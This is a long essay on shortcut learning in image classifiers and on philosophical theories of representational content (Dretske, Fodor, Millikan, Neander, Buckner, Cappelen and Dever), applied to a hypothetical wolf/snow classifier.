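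Paren also compared transformers with multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks like the one described at the beginning. The transformers handled noisy features better but were worse at learning complex ones, even when those features were highly predictive and there was plenty of data. The perceptrons had the opposite strengths. The comparison is not entirely even, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings. Scimeca and colleagues had found a similar order of preference in every type of network they tried, so the order may be widely shared while its strength varies.

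Even the extreme result with digits and vehicles may not be inevitable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the same task and reports that networks that respond to the vehicles can be found with a method that treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features. Shah and colleagues established a strong tendency of the standard training methods they tried.

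Availability is also still difficult to measure. In the experiments of *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label, so the two properties are harder to separate in measurement than in definition. On Waterbirds, the measure also failed to detect a shortcut that the network learned later than another one. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that so many of these studies use partly artificial data because there is no general and rigorous definition of a feature, and features are easier to identify when researchers have put them there. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) likewise notes that earlier measures depend on carefully controlled datasets, and finds that the role of simplicity bias differs between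 image tasks.

### The 2026 cue-precision study

Park and colleagues measured how classifiers' choices change as a confound becomes more reliable. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cars, ships and birds. They laid a semi-transparent texture over each photograph, with one texture for each class. The match probability is how often a photograph received the texture of its own class, and with ten classes, 0.10 is chance. They then tested the classifiers on conflict cases, in which the object and the texture belonged to different classes. Conflict accuracy is the share of these cases in which the classifier named the object, and texture choice is the share in which it named the texture's class.

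The experiment had two versions. The first froze seven image representations, most of them from large pretrained networks, and trained only a probe on top. The second trained every weight of two networks, a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18.

| Match probability | Frozen: conflict accuracy | Frozen: texture choice | End to end: conflict accuracy | End to end: texture choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
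| 0.10 | 0.569 | 0.049 | 0.305 | 0.068 |
| 0.25 | 0.552 | 0.099 | 0.243 | 0.290 |
| 0.50 | 0.508 | 0.183 | 0.154 | 0.558 |
| 0.75 | 0.449 | 0.293 | 0.088 | 0.747 |
| 1.00 | 0.114 | 0.855 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

With frozen encoders, conflict accuracy falls by 0.12 as the match probability rises from 0.10 to 0.75, and by another 0.335 as it rises from 0.75 to 1.00. So even a moderate share of conflict cases in the training data kept the probe from relying mainly on the texture. The networks trained end to end benefited much less, and at a match probability of 0.75 they already followed the texture in three quarters of the conflict cases.

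A frozen encoder has already learned a good deal about objects from other data, and training the probe only sets how much weight each existing feature gets. The frozen-encoder result therefore shows how easily someone can fit a texture classifier to those features, not how the encoder came to have them. In end-to-end training, the network has to learn the features and the decision together, and it can come to rely on texture before it has learned much about objects. The accuracies in the two halves of the table are not directly comparable. Even with an uninformative texture, the end-to-end networks' outputs matched the object in only 0.305 of conflict cases and the texture in 0.068, so most of their errors were unrelated to the confound.

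Park and colleagues then trained the end-to-end networks further on pictures in which texture again strongly predicted the class. One epoch (one pass through the data) undid the benefit of favorable initial training data. For networks that had begun with a match probability of 0.10, conflict accuracy fell from 0.305 to 0.047 and texture choice rose from 0.068 to 0.827. After 48 epochs, all the networks followed the texture in every conflict case, regardless of their initial training data.

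When Park and colleagues trained the probes on degraded pictures whose texture still predicted the class perfectly, conflict accuracy was 0.056, even lower than with clear pictures. For one encoder, a vision transformer, accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 0.894 with clear pictures and a match probability of 0.50, and nearly the same, 0.891, with degraded pictures and a match probability of 1.00. Its conflict accuracy was 0.725 in the first condition and 0.037 in the second. Poor general performance therefore cannot explain this difference in conflict accuracy.

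Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. On handwritten digits filled with textures, the average conflict accuracy of frozen probes fell from 0.589 when the match probability was at chance level to 0.005 when it was 1.00. Park and colleagues also trained two small networks on such digits, then fine-tuned them for an epoch, and found that the severity depended on the architecture. After initial training at a match probability of 1.00, conflict accuracy was 0.032 for a convolutional network and 0.480 for one based on attention, the mechanism that transformers use.

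The direction of these results should carry over to other prominent confounds, but the numbers are specific to these textures. An artificial overlay covers the whole picture, including the object, and looks the same in every photograph of a class. A natural confound such as the snow around a wolf leaves the object uncovered and varies with the light and the weather. A stronger overlay also hides more of the object. As Park and colleagues raised the overlay's strength from 0.15 to 0.50, conflict accuracy at a match probability of 0.10 fell from 0.704 to 0.520, although texture choice rose only from 0.033 to 0.056. At a match probability of 1.00, conflict accuracy was 0.282 with the faintest overlay and 0.078 with the strongest. The order of the conditions stayed the same at every strength, but the size of the effect changed.

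### What to expect from the wolf network

In data set A, the animal and the snow are equally predictive, so which one the network learns should depend on their availability. Snow is bright and nearly uniform, and it usually covers more of the picture than the wolf does. Properties like these gave a feature an advantage in the experiments described here. If the engineers train their network from random weights, they should expect its decision basis to be mainly the snow, or something still simpler such as the brightness of the lower half of the picture. They should be less confident if they start from a pretrained network, in which the animal may already be more available. Pretraining does not guarantee that the network will use the animal, as the results for the frozen encoders at a match probability of 1.00 and the pretrained networks on Waterbirds show.

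The outcome for data set B is harder to predict. Its match probability of 0.95 lies between 0.75 and 1.00, the interval over which Park and colleagues' frozen probes changed most, and they tested no values inside it. The number of classes also differs. With ten classes and a match probability of 0.75, the texture carries about half of the information needed to determine the label, whereas snow in data set B carries 71 percent. Shah and colleagues' result suggests that the network might use snow alone and memorise the exceptions. On Marty and colleagues' account, the outcome depends on whether "wolf" requires fewer than 286 extra bits, and nobody knows how many bits a particular network requires for a muzzle. Held-out photographs with the same 5 percent of conflict cases would give a first indication. A snow detector should get about 95 percent of them right and a wolf detector nearly all,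 a difference of about five pictures if the engineers set aside only 100.

Hermann and Lampinen suggest probing an untrained network to predict which features it will use, which takes little computation. The engineers could try this before training, but not with the photographs of data set A, because a probe for wolves and a probe for snow would be trained on the same pictures with the same labels and so would be the same probe. They would need photographs in which the animal and the ground vary independently, and they could also use those to test the trained network directly. Until someone runs that test, it is reasonable to guess that the network's decision basis is snow, but a few dozen photographs of dogs in snow and wolves on grass could overturn that guess.

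## What the training history can settle

The engineers may be able to find out what the "wolf" unit represents without taking new photographs. They have the 1,000 old ones, the labels and, if they kept it, a record of how every weight changed. Many philosophers hold that an inner state gets its content from its past, through evolution or learning. If so, the record might contain an answer even though several descriptions fit the finished network equally well.

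### Why causes alone are not enough

The disjunction problem defeats the simplest causal theory. On that theory, the "wolf" unit represents whatever activates it, so its activation by a dog in snow would never be an error. *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (Fodor, 1984) gives the best-known version of the problem.

Counting only the causes that operate under normal conditions does not repair the theory. It would exclude a fox in dim light, which may trigger someone's internal state for dogs, because a nearby fox in good light will not trigger it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes two remaining problems. Even in perfect light, a dog affects the brain by way of a pattern on the retina, so that pattern is a normal cause too. And if only dogs trigger the state in good light, it might represent "dog in good light" rather than "dog". The repair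 helps even less with the wolf unit, because the unit's normal conditions are presumably those of its training, and in data set A the wolves and the snow always appeared together.

### Dretske's theory of recruitment

The philosopher Fred Dretske looked to learning for the difference between causes that fix content and causes that do not. He began with a strict notion of indication. A state N indicates a condition F if

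P(F|N) = 1

F always holds when N occurs, provided certain background conditions stay in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a doorbell. Where only people ring doorbells, the sound indicates that a person is at the door. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels rang them, the sound would no longer indicate that.

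Because a representation can be wrong and an indicator cannot, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it acquires this function when learning recruits it. Suppose activation along one direction in a pretrained network is already high for wolves and low for dogs. Further training connects this direction to the "wolf" output because the direction indicates wolves. If the activation is later high for a dog, the direction has failed to perform its function and so misrepresents the dog as a wolf. In Dretske's terms, the activation is the *triggering cause* of the output. The *structuring cause* is the fact that the direction indicated wolves during learning, which explains why its activation now produces that output. The theory fits a network with random starting weights less neatly, because training has to build the indicator and connect it to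 the output at the same time.

Dretske saw that recruitment might not single out one content. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down along the earth's magnetic field, towards sediment with little oxygen. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The magnets have then misrepresented where oxygen is low if their function is to indicate that, but they have misrepresented nothing if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field.

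He replied that a creature with determinate content must be able to keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing, so no fixed list of nearer cues could be what its state represents. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete when the creature dies, because it then stops learning. For a classifier, the list is complete once the engineers fix the weights.

### Buckner's dilemma

Buckner (2022) argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that Dretske's theory cannot both assign determinate contents and give a realistic account of error. If a state N indicates a feature F only when P(F|N) = 1, then N represents whatever it perfectly correlated with during learning and can be wrong only later, in a different environment. Buckner objects that learners constantly make mistakes during training, that real environments rarely offer perfect signals, and that people keep improving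 their skills for decades.

The first objection applies fully to the wolf network. With random weights, its "wolf" unit responds about equally to wolves and dogs, and training improves it by correcting its errors. A defender of strict indication could say that the unit has no content until training ends. The point about lifelong learning matters less here because a classifier's training ends.

If indication instead requires only a correlation, with P(F|N) below 1, error during learning is possible, but several conditions qualify as what the state indicates. Buckner imagines a bird whose internal state correlates to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, all of which also correlate with the reward. Reinforcement learning responds only to the strength of such correlations, so there is no clear reason to choose one of the four as the content. In Buckner's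 own theory, content depends instead on how a system corrects itself after an error.

Data set A is a bigger problem for Dretske's account than Buckner's dilemma suggests, because even strict indication does not determine the unit's content. If the unit is active for exactly the 500 wolf photographs, P(wolf|N) and P(snow|N) are both 1. In data set B, the two can differ. If the network sorts all the photographs correctly, P(wolf|N) is 1 and P(snow|N) is 475/500 = 0.95. If it sorts purely by the ground, the two values are reversed. But a network that relies on snow and has memorised the 50 exceptions also has P(wolf|N) = 1 on the training photographs. It would count as a wolf detector under strict indication, although it would classify almost any new dog in snow as a wolf.

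### What if the dog had been in the training data?

Fodor's objection to Dretske concerns things the learner never encountered. Data set A contains no dog in snow. Suppose the trained network is shown a picture of one and its "wolf" unit activates. Dretske wants to call this an error. Fodor asks whether the picture would have activated the unit during the learning period. If it would have, the unit was already responsive to dogs in snow, so its content includes them and the later activation is correct. If it would not have, there is no reason to expect it to do so later. There is no error in either case.

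Engineers can run this thought experiment on a real network. They can save a copy at any stage of training, feed it the dog in snow without changing any weights, and record the activation. The final copy has the same weights as the network in use, so it must respond in the same way, which makes Fodor right on this reading of the question.

However, the question can also be about what would have happened if the picture had been in the training data with the label "dog". Activating the "wolf" unit would then have led to a correction. If the network gave "wolf" a probability of 0.9, the picture would push it towards the correct label nine times as strongly as a photograph whose correct label it gave 0.9. After enough passes through the data, the network would probably stop calling this dog a wolf, though it might simply have memorised the picture. We could then call the activation a mistake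 that training would have corrected.

This second reading allows for error, but it relies on the label that someone would have given to a picture nobody labelled. That label depends on what the labellers mean by "wolf". Dretske and Fodor could not use such a fact, because they wanted to explain how states get their meaning without presupposing that anything already has meaning. Engineers can use it, but they would then be relying on their own intentions as well as on the training record.

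### Selection for a property

Other philosophers base content on biological function. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Evolution selected hearts that do both, but it selected *for* pumping only, because pumping helped animals survive and the noise did not. A property is selected for only if it helped cause the success of the things that had it. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, so a function sets a standard that a thing can fail to meet. Selection-based theories explain misrepresentation as a failure of this kind.

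These theories disagree about which part of the history matters. Their usual example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things and so catches flies. Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the frog's internal state. Snapping fed ancestral frogs only when food was in front of them, so she concludes that the state represents frog food. Frogs also needed gravity, but gravity does not vary with the state, so on her theory it is not part of the content. That restriction would not exclude snow from the wolf unit's content, because in data set A snow varies with the unit's activation exactly as wolves do.

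Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, also derives content from the conditions for success. If a representation prompts behaviour that has a purpose, its content is the condition under which the behaviour will achieve that purpose, regardless of what usually causes the representation. Vervet monkeys look up when they hear their eagle alarm. Papineau supposes that most of these alarms are responses to clouds and aeroplanes. The call would still mean "eagle", because looking up is useful only when there is an eagle. Similarly, a wolf alarm could be false most of the time and still represent wolves.

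Karen Neander looks instead at the causes that a system evolved to respond to. A frog's visual system is not sensitive to nutritional value, and evolution cannot select for a sensitivity that no frog ever had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her theory implies that the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving. A healthy frog that snaps at a moving speck of dirt has misrepresented the speck on Papineau's theory but not on Neander's.

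The difference is easiest to see in Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, imaginary animals whose predators, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu sensitive to red and attracted to it, so they climb the hills to see the sunrise and escape the snorf. On Neander's theory, their internal state represents red, while on Millikan's it represents the absence of snorf, even though these kimu would walk towards a red flag in the middle of a pack of snorf. Pietroski thinks this shows that Millikan's theory is wrong. Papineau replies that if the state does nothing but help the kimu avoid snorf, the absence of snorf is a reasonable content for it. If the kimu had a general visual system that guided many kinds of behaviour, its states might well represent red.

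A wolf classifier that responds to snow resembles the kimu, but its training history lacks the conflict cases found in theirs. Approaching red things usually does the kimu no good, and those cases show that the benefit came from the absence of snorf, not from the colour. In data set A, answering "wolf" when there is snow always reduces the loss, so Papineau's method has no case in which one condition for success holds without the other.

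Neander's theory gives a clearer result and helps explain why a network might represent wolves by their muzzles but not by snow. A wolf's muzzle is part of the causal chain from the wolf to the pixels, but snow is not, because wolves do not cause snow. A network that responds only to snow is therefore not responding to wolves in Neander's sense.

### Wolves or the signs of wolves?

Ryder (2006), in *On thinking of kinds*, raises a problem that would remain even if the engineers removed every confound from their photographs. A network detects wolves by their local signs, such as grey fur, long muzzles and pointed ears, so whenever detecting wolves helped to reduce the loss, detecting these signs helped too. Why, then, should the internal category represent wolves rather than "grey fur or a long muzzle or pointed ears"? A dog that looks exactly like a wolf would fit the second content but not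 the first.

Ryder raises this objection against Dretske and Millikan, and reports that Dretske conceded in correspondence that his theory has difficulty with kinds. Neander partly answers it by arguing that if a system responds to nearer causes as a means of responding to a more distant one, its state represents the distant one. But this applies only if there was selection for responding to wolves, which Ryder calls into question.

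Ryder's own answer is that the brain's predictive network evolved to exploit kinds themselves. The members of a kind share many properties for an underlying reason, such as common ancestry, so someone who has observed a few of those properties in an animal can predict others. A system built to use such patterns can represent the kind as well as its signs. A classifier trained only to answer "wolf" or "dog" has less need to do so, because it never has to predict an animal's howl or diet from its muzzle.

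### From philosophy to interpretability

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue published on an online forum, applies selection-based theories to neural networks. In it, John and Steve discuss a network with a direction for horses that sometimes activates for a cow at night. The direction might represent horses and sometimes activate in error, but a researcher who only looks for correlations might conclude that it responds to several unrelated things. John therefore suggests that researchers find out what training optimised the direction to do, as well as what it does now. He is not convinced this is the right approach, but says it at least addresses misrepresentation, which a search for correlations does not.

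A commenter on the dialogue rejects the appeal to purpose, arguing that activating a "horse" state for a cow is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a torch will reveal. We can also mistake a star for a comet, although the difference may never have mattered to our ancestors' survival. This objection is reasonable against theories that rely only on evolutionary benefit, but learning can supply functions that evolution does not. The commenter's test is also hard to apply to the wolf network, which outputs only two probabilities and predicts nothing else about the animal.

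### The argument from equal loss

If John's suggestion is right, the engineers should ask what training optimised their "wolf" unit for. There is an argument that data set A leaves this question without an answer:

1. Training changes the weights only through the loss.
2. The loss depends only on the network's outputs and the labels.
3. On data set A, a wolf detector and a snow detector that are equally confident produce the same outputs, and so have the same loss.
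4. Training on data set A therefore cannot favour one over the other.
5. A training history can fix the content of an internal category only by favouring one candidate over the others.
6. The history therefore cannot settle whether the category represents wolves or snow.

The first two steps describe ordinary training, and the third follows from the photographs in data set A. The fifth summarises an assumption common to selection-based theories. The inference from equal loss to undetermined content is our own, modelled on Fodor's argument that natural selection cannot have favoured detecting flies over detecting small, dark, moving things, or the reverse, if the two always coincide where frogs live. The usual reply is that two properties can coincide and still have different effects, so only one of them may have contributed to selection. A similar reply applies to training.

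**The updates ran through particular image features.** Training uses the slope of the loss as well as its value, and the slope depends on which units are active. Consider a weight that connects an earlier unit to the "wolf" output. For a wolf photograph, the training program changes this weight by

change = r × (1 − p) × a

where r is the step size, p is the probability that the network gives "wolf", and a is the earlier unit's activation. Suppose r is 0.1 and p is 0.5. If the bright ground gives one unit an activation of 1, its weight grows by 0.05. If the muzzle gives another unit an activation of only 0.1, its weight grows by 0.005. When the same photograph comes round again, the ground's added contribution to the output is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the muzzle's is 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005, a hundred times smaller.

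Step 4 is therefore ambiguous. The loss doesn't favour a finished wolf detector over a finished snow detector, but the training process can still favour one of them. Selection for a property depends on causes, so if the brightness of the ground caused nearly all of the change in the updates, then on a theory like Neander's, training can count as having selected for a response to bright ground. We think this reply defeats the argument as a general claim about training histories.

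It doesn't establish the wolf interpretation, however. If the updates ran mainly through the muzzle and the fur, Ryder's question about local signs still applies. The engineers also can't read the answer directly from their records. A record might show that the weight from unit 37 grew fastest, but they would still need to know what unit 37 responds to. On the photographs in data set A, a unit that responds to muzzles can look the same as one that responds to snow. To tell the two apart, the engineers would have to test saved copies of the network on new pictures in which the animal and the ground vary independently.

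The people who wrote the labels were responding to the animals, not the snow. They would still have written "wolf" for a wolf on grass and "dog" for a dog in snow. The loss measures agreement with those labels, so on a theory that bases content on success, this might be enough to make "wolf" the category's content.

But suppose other people had labelled data set A by looking only at the ground, and had used the word "wolf" for snow. They would have produced the same 1,000 labels. With the same starting weights and the same order of photographs, every update would have been the same. How the labellers would have labelled other pictures had no effect on the network. So if the network represents wolves, what a network represents can depend on facts that had no influence on its weights.

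Philosophers can accept this, since many already hold that content depends partly on things outside the system. But the content then follows the labellers' intentions however badly the network works. A network that had learned to detect the camera's timestamp would still represent wolves, as long as competent people had labelled the pictures. This makes it easy to say when the network is wrong, but nearly removes the difference between what the network was meant to detect and what it represents. The labellers' habits therefore seem to us a better guide to what the network should detect than to what it represents.

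### Identical weights, different histories

Training on the two groups' labels would produce two networks with the same weights and therefore the same output for every possible photograph. If content depends on the labellers, one network represents wolves and the other represents snow, so when both activate their "wolf" unit for a dog in snow, only the first makes a mistake. No experiment on the networks could reveal this difference, but the written instructions to the labellers might.

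Donald Davidson described a more extreme case in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, particles form an exact physical copy of a living person. This Swampman talks and behaves as the original would. But he has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything, so on a purely historical theory none of his inner states is about anything. Many people find this hard to believe. The equivalent for a classifier would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the weights of a trained network.

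Defenders of historical theories have two main replies. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that produces a replica of his old car, except that its fuel gauge does not move with the fuel. Nobody designed this gauge to measure anything, and it has never done so, which counts against our intuition that it is broken. If that intuition is wrong, our intuition that Swampman has thoughts may be wrong too. Others, including Millikan and Neander, compare content with water. A liquid might look and taste exactly like water but not be water, because its chemical composition is different. Swampman's states might likewise resemble thoughts but lack the history that makes something a thought.

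Some critics answer that a science should classify things by what they can do, and Swampman can do everything the original can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this rule would exclude many real kidneys, including those of people on dialysis, because they no longer do what kidneys are for. For the classifier, whether to sort by ability or by history depends on the purpose. Predicting its next output requires only the weights, but calling an output an error also requires a standard, and history is one possible source of it.

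Landau and Keren point to an intermediate position in the philosopher Nicholas Shea's work. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they can acquire it as he acts, gets feedback and develops stable patterns of success. Landau and Keren consider this promising for AI systems, because it allows functions to come from learning and design as well as from evolution. A classifier made of random numbers could not acquire content through learning while its weights stayed fixed, since feedback could not change it, but it could if engineers trained it further.

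An ordinary copy of a trained network differs from Davidson's Swampman, who matches Davidson purely by coincidence. A downloaded copy of the wolf network has its weights because training produced them in the original, so a historical theory can appeal to that training. If the person who downloaded it knows nothing about the training, the theory still implies that the category has a content but gives them no way to find out what it is.

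### How the two data sets compare

The theories differ less on data set B than on data set A, because B's 50 conflict cases give snow detectors and wolf detectors different losses. The earlier network, which gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 when there is snow and 0.1 when there is none, has an average loss on data set B of 0.95 × 0.105 + 0.05 × 2.303 ≈ 0.215, about twice that of an equally confident wolf detector. The argument from equal loss therefore no longer applies to wolves and snow.

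| What fixes the content | Data set A | Data set B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict indication | Open: wolves and snow both have P = 1 | Wolves, if the network sorts every photograph correctly |
| Weak indication | Open | Wolves correlate better with the label, but snow still qualifies |
| Conditions for success | Open, unless the labellers' habits count | Wolves or their local signs |
| Causes that training selected for a response to | Whatever drove the updates, probably snow or brightness | Whatever drove the updates, which may still be mostly snow |

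The last two rows can conflict for the same network. Suppose a network trained on data set B relies on snow and has memorised the 50 exceptions. Answering "wolf" reduced the loss only when there was a wolf, so on a theory based on success, the network can count as representing wolves and as wrong when it labels a new dog in snow "wolf". But the updates worked mainly through the network's response to snow, so on a theory like Neander's, the category represents snow, or snow with some exceptions, and the network's response to the new dog may be correct.

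More conflict cases would reduce this disagreement. If half the wolves stood on grass and half the dogs in snow, the ground would carry no information about the label, and relying on it would not help the network. Both kinds of theory would then rule out snow as the content. They would still differ on whether the category represents wolves or the look of wolves, and no number of photographs of ordinary wolves and dogs could settle that.

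## What use, design and later correction can settle

Suppose the engineers finish training on data set A, fix the weights and install the classifier beside a pasture. When the "wolf" output wins, an alarm sounds and a farmer brings in the sheep. Over a year the camera photographs 1,000 animals, and the network turns out to rely on nothing but snow. (These numbers, too, are made up.)

| | In snow | On grass |
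|---|---|---|
| Wolves | 40 | 60 |
| Dogs | 160 | 740 |

The alarm sounds 200 times, for 40 wolves and 160 dogs, and stays silent for the 60 wolves on grass. This is irrelevant under a purely historical theory of content because it happened after training. It matters under other theories, in which content depends on what the activation leads to, on the people who built and use the classifier, or on how the system would change after a mistake.

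### Information and use

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds two principles behind most theories of content. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. According to the use principle, it represents the target of the processing and behaviour it drives. For example, if strengthening a unit's activation makes a system talk about cats or seek them out, that is some evidence that the unit represents cats.

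Chalmers reports a widespread belief that neither information nor use is enough to determine content. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use is often compatible with several contents. Many theories therefore appeal to both. Jacqueline Harding, who applies these principles to the interpretation of AI systems, adds that the state must be able to misrepresent. Chalmers regards this more as a test that a theory of content must pass than as something that determines content.

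For the wolf alarm, the two principles conflict. On the pasture, snow is present every time the "wolf" unit activates, but a wolf is present only 20 percent of the time. Judged by information, the unit therefore refers to snow, at least if the relevant conditions are the current ones. If they are the conditions of training, wolves and snow are tied again. Judged by use, it refers to wolves, since the farmer's response makes sense only as protection against wolves. A theory that requires both must specify how much information is enough, because the activation does carry a little information about wolves. They appear in 20 percent of the pictures that set off the alarm, compared with 10 percent of all the pictures.

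### Who or what uses the category

On Nicholas Shea's account, a state represents the condition that explains why the processes that use it succeed. On 40 occasions the farmer brought in the sheep, which protected them because a wolf was there. Snow is relevant to the explanation only because it accompanied the wolf. This would be true even if wolves and snow always occurred together, since snow was not the threat to the sheep. The category therefore represents wolves, and the 160 alarms for dogs were errors.

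But the farmer is not part of the network. In philosophers' usual examples, one part of an animal uses a state that another part produces, as when a frog's visual state guides its tongue. Inside the classifier, only the final step uses the "wolf" unit, turning two activations into two probabilities. That step would do the same arithmetic if the unit responded to the camera's timestamp, so its success doesn't show whether the unit represents wolves or snow. The training program also used the output to compute the loss, but appealing to that use leads back to the confounded training history. The only remaining user is whoever acts on the label. If the engineers never install the classifier, there is no such user. If a ski resort runs the same file to report snow, then on this view the category represents snow at the resort and wolves at the farm.

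Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, ties a network's representations more closely to its training. He considers patterns of activation across a layer, rather than single units, and the task the network was trained to perform. Training assigns different regions of the possible inputs to different outputs, and to a first approximation, the right output for one region can't be inferred from the right output for another. Data set A contains only photographs of wolves in snow and dogs on grass. If those photographs and their labels define the task, it has no right answer for a dog in snow, so there is no success or failure for a representation's content to explain. Describing the task as "recognising wolves" does give an answer, but it relies on what the engineers wanted.

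A theory based on use can also assign contents much more modest than "wolf". In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies such a theory to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language-processing programs use to represent words. He concludes that they describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. By analogy, the wolf category might describe a photograph as belonging with those labelled "wolf", without describing any animal.

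Many things that correlate with a brain state can help to guide behaviour successfully. For example, flies may do so for a toad that can detect only little black dots. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, proposes the stricter requirement that a state's content should include only what later parts of the system can decode, regardless of what a scientist with good instruments can decode.

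Suppose one layer of the wolf network carries information about both the ground and the muzzle, but every connection from the muzzle-sensitive units to later layers has a weight of zero. An engineer could still decode the muzzle information from that layer, but later layers could not use it. Heemskerk's requirement would therefore exclude the muzzle from the content. The requirement helps less with the "wolf" unit itself. The next step receives a single number, which is the same whether we interpret it as a sign of snow or of wolves. The farmer can tell the two apart by looking out of the window, but that relies on the farmer's ability to discriminate, not the network's.

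The main difficulty for accounts based on use is that content can change while the network stays the same. These accounts explain why acting on the output works when it does, but predicting the next alarm, at the farm or at the ski resort, requires knowing about the snow.

### Content from outside the network

Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) accepts that content depends on things outside the system. In its example, a bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application because an AI system called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550 out of 1,000. She asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of ten layers with 128 units each and about 150,000 connections. It also shows her the system's input, a list of about 100,000 numbers that includes her Twitter follower count, but neither the diagram nor the list answers her question.

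Cappelen and Dever compare looking for content inside the network to examining a dollar bill's molecules and threads to find out why it has value. The bill has value because of how people treat it. In their view, SmartCredit's output likewise gets its content from the system's relations to people and to its surroundings.

Cappelen and Dever adapt Saul Kripke's theory of names to AI systems. On Kripke's theory, parents name a baby, and other people pick up the name from one another, each intending to use it for the same person. Someone far along this chain can refer to Richard Feynman without being able to identify him, knowing only that he is a famous physicist. SmartCredit, their example of a credit-scoring network, never names or points at anything and has no intentions, so they suggest that its training plays this role instead. People coded past applicants as high or low risk, and a scoring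 function rewarded the network for matching the codes, which anchored its output to the property of being high risk. By the same reasoning, training on photographs that people had coded as wolves would anchor a classifier's "wolf" output to wolves.

Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways to understand this anchoring. On the first, the output might be anchored to the property that all the cases with one label in fact share. In data set A, that leaves the content open, because all 500 photographs labelled "wolf" show both wolves and snow. In data set B, they all show wolves, but not all show snow. However, a few labelling errors can change the shared property. If a programmer called Pat mistakenly marks three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk, the property that the marked cases share may then be "high risk, or one of A, B and C". One dog mislabelled as a wolf would have the same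 effect in data set B.

Alternatively, the output might be anchored to the property the coders intended to mark. It would then mean "wolf" for both data sets, even if the coders mislabeled a few examples. But if Pat invents extra applicants to enlarge the data set, there is no independent fact about whether they are high risk, so the output might be anchored to what Pat considers risky.

Even the choice of loss function could affect what the category refers to. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the logarithmic loss rises by 50 percent, but the Brier score, which adds up squared errors, rises by less than 2 percent. Networks trained with these two measures can therefore make different compromises on difficult cases. Cappelen and Dever imagine that bitcoin speculators are hard to assess. One version of their theory might then assign the content "high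 risk" and another "bitcoin speculator, or high risk for some other reason". To decide between versions, they ask which one would give the system's interpreters the most knowledge.

In the pasture case, this rule seems to favour "snow", which is odd because nobody needs an alarm to find out that it has snowed. A farmer who takes the alarm to mean "snow" reliably forms 200 true beliefs, while one who takes it to mean "wolf" forms only 40 true beliefs out of 200, and those are true by luck, so most philosophers would not call them knowledge. If the dogs stayed indoors all winter, every alarm would be for a wolf, and "wolf" would give the farmer knowledge worth having. Cappelen and Dever accept that what a system's output is about can depend on its surroundings and on its interpreters' aims.

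The word "wolf" on the screen plausibly refers to wolves even though the network tracks snow, because the engineers put an English word there and the farmer reads it as English. The message "wolf" is therefore false when there is a dog in the snow. Similarly, someone can use Feynman's name to refer to him and be wrong about almost everything concerning him.

The label can settle what the classifier's output means to the farmer, but it is much less plausible that the label also settles what the internal category represents. Cappelen and Dever apply their theory to outputs in words, and leave internal states that never appear as output for later work. Kripke's speaker is also connected to Feynman by an intention to use the name as others do, and the wolf network has no such intention.

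### Content from later corrections

Cappelen and Dever also imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its own categories after training. It might learn to correct its makers' mistakes, find a medically better category than cancer, or drift towards a useless collection of blood measurements. Cappelen and Dever doubt that any simple application of Kripke's theory can show whether its outputs are still about cancer.

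Buckner's theory is designed for learners that keep correcting themselves. He holds that a representation's content is the property in the learner's environment that the representation is likely to track better through error correction, if the learner revises it at all. For example, his three-year-old daughter called a tiger a "big kitty". She could not yet tell cats from tigers, but she would predictably learn to. On his theory, her representation was therefore already about cats, and she was wrong about the tiger.

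Buckner argues that the learner detects errors using only its current expectations and what it currently perceives, so a future state doesn't have to cause a present error. If the learner takes a decoy for a duck, it expects quacking. When no quacking comes, it has evidence of a mistake and may give more weight to quacking next time, without needing to know where its revisions will end.

Frogs that keep snapping at pellets no matter how often they get no food do not have contents of this kind, although Buckner allows that simpler creatures may have simpler kinds of content. He will not assign an animal any content that goes beyond the best discriminations it could ever learn to make.

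Buckner sets aside supervised networks, which learn from labels supplied from outside, because the labels already provide what a theory of content should explain. The wolf classifier is supervised, and it also doesn't correct its own errors, because the engineers froze its weights. Using his theory to decide what its category refers to therefore means extending the theory.

Under the strict extension, the frozen classifier is like the frog. The classifier made 220 errors in its first year and would make the same 220 in an identical second year. On this view, its category has no forward-looking content and at most indicates snow in some simpler sense.

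On a looser extension, what the category refers to depends on what it would come to track if training resumed. More photographs like those in data set A would not teach the network to separate wolves from snow. The pasture photographs, labelled by the farmer, would probably shift the category towards wolves, while the same photographs labelled by the ski resort would keep it on snow. The answer therefore depends on who writes the labels, which is the problem that led Buckner to set such networks aside.

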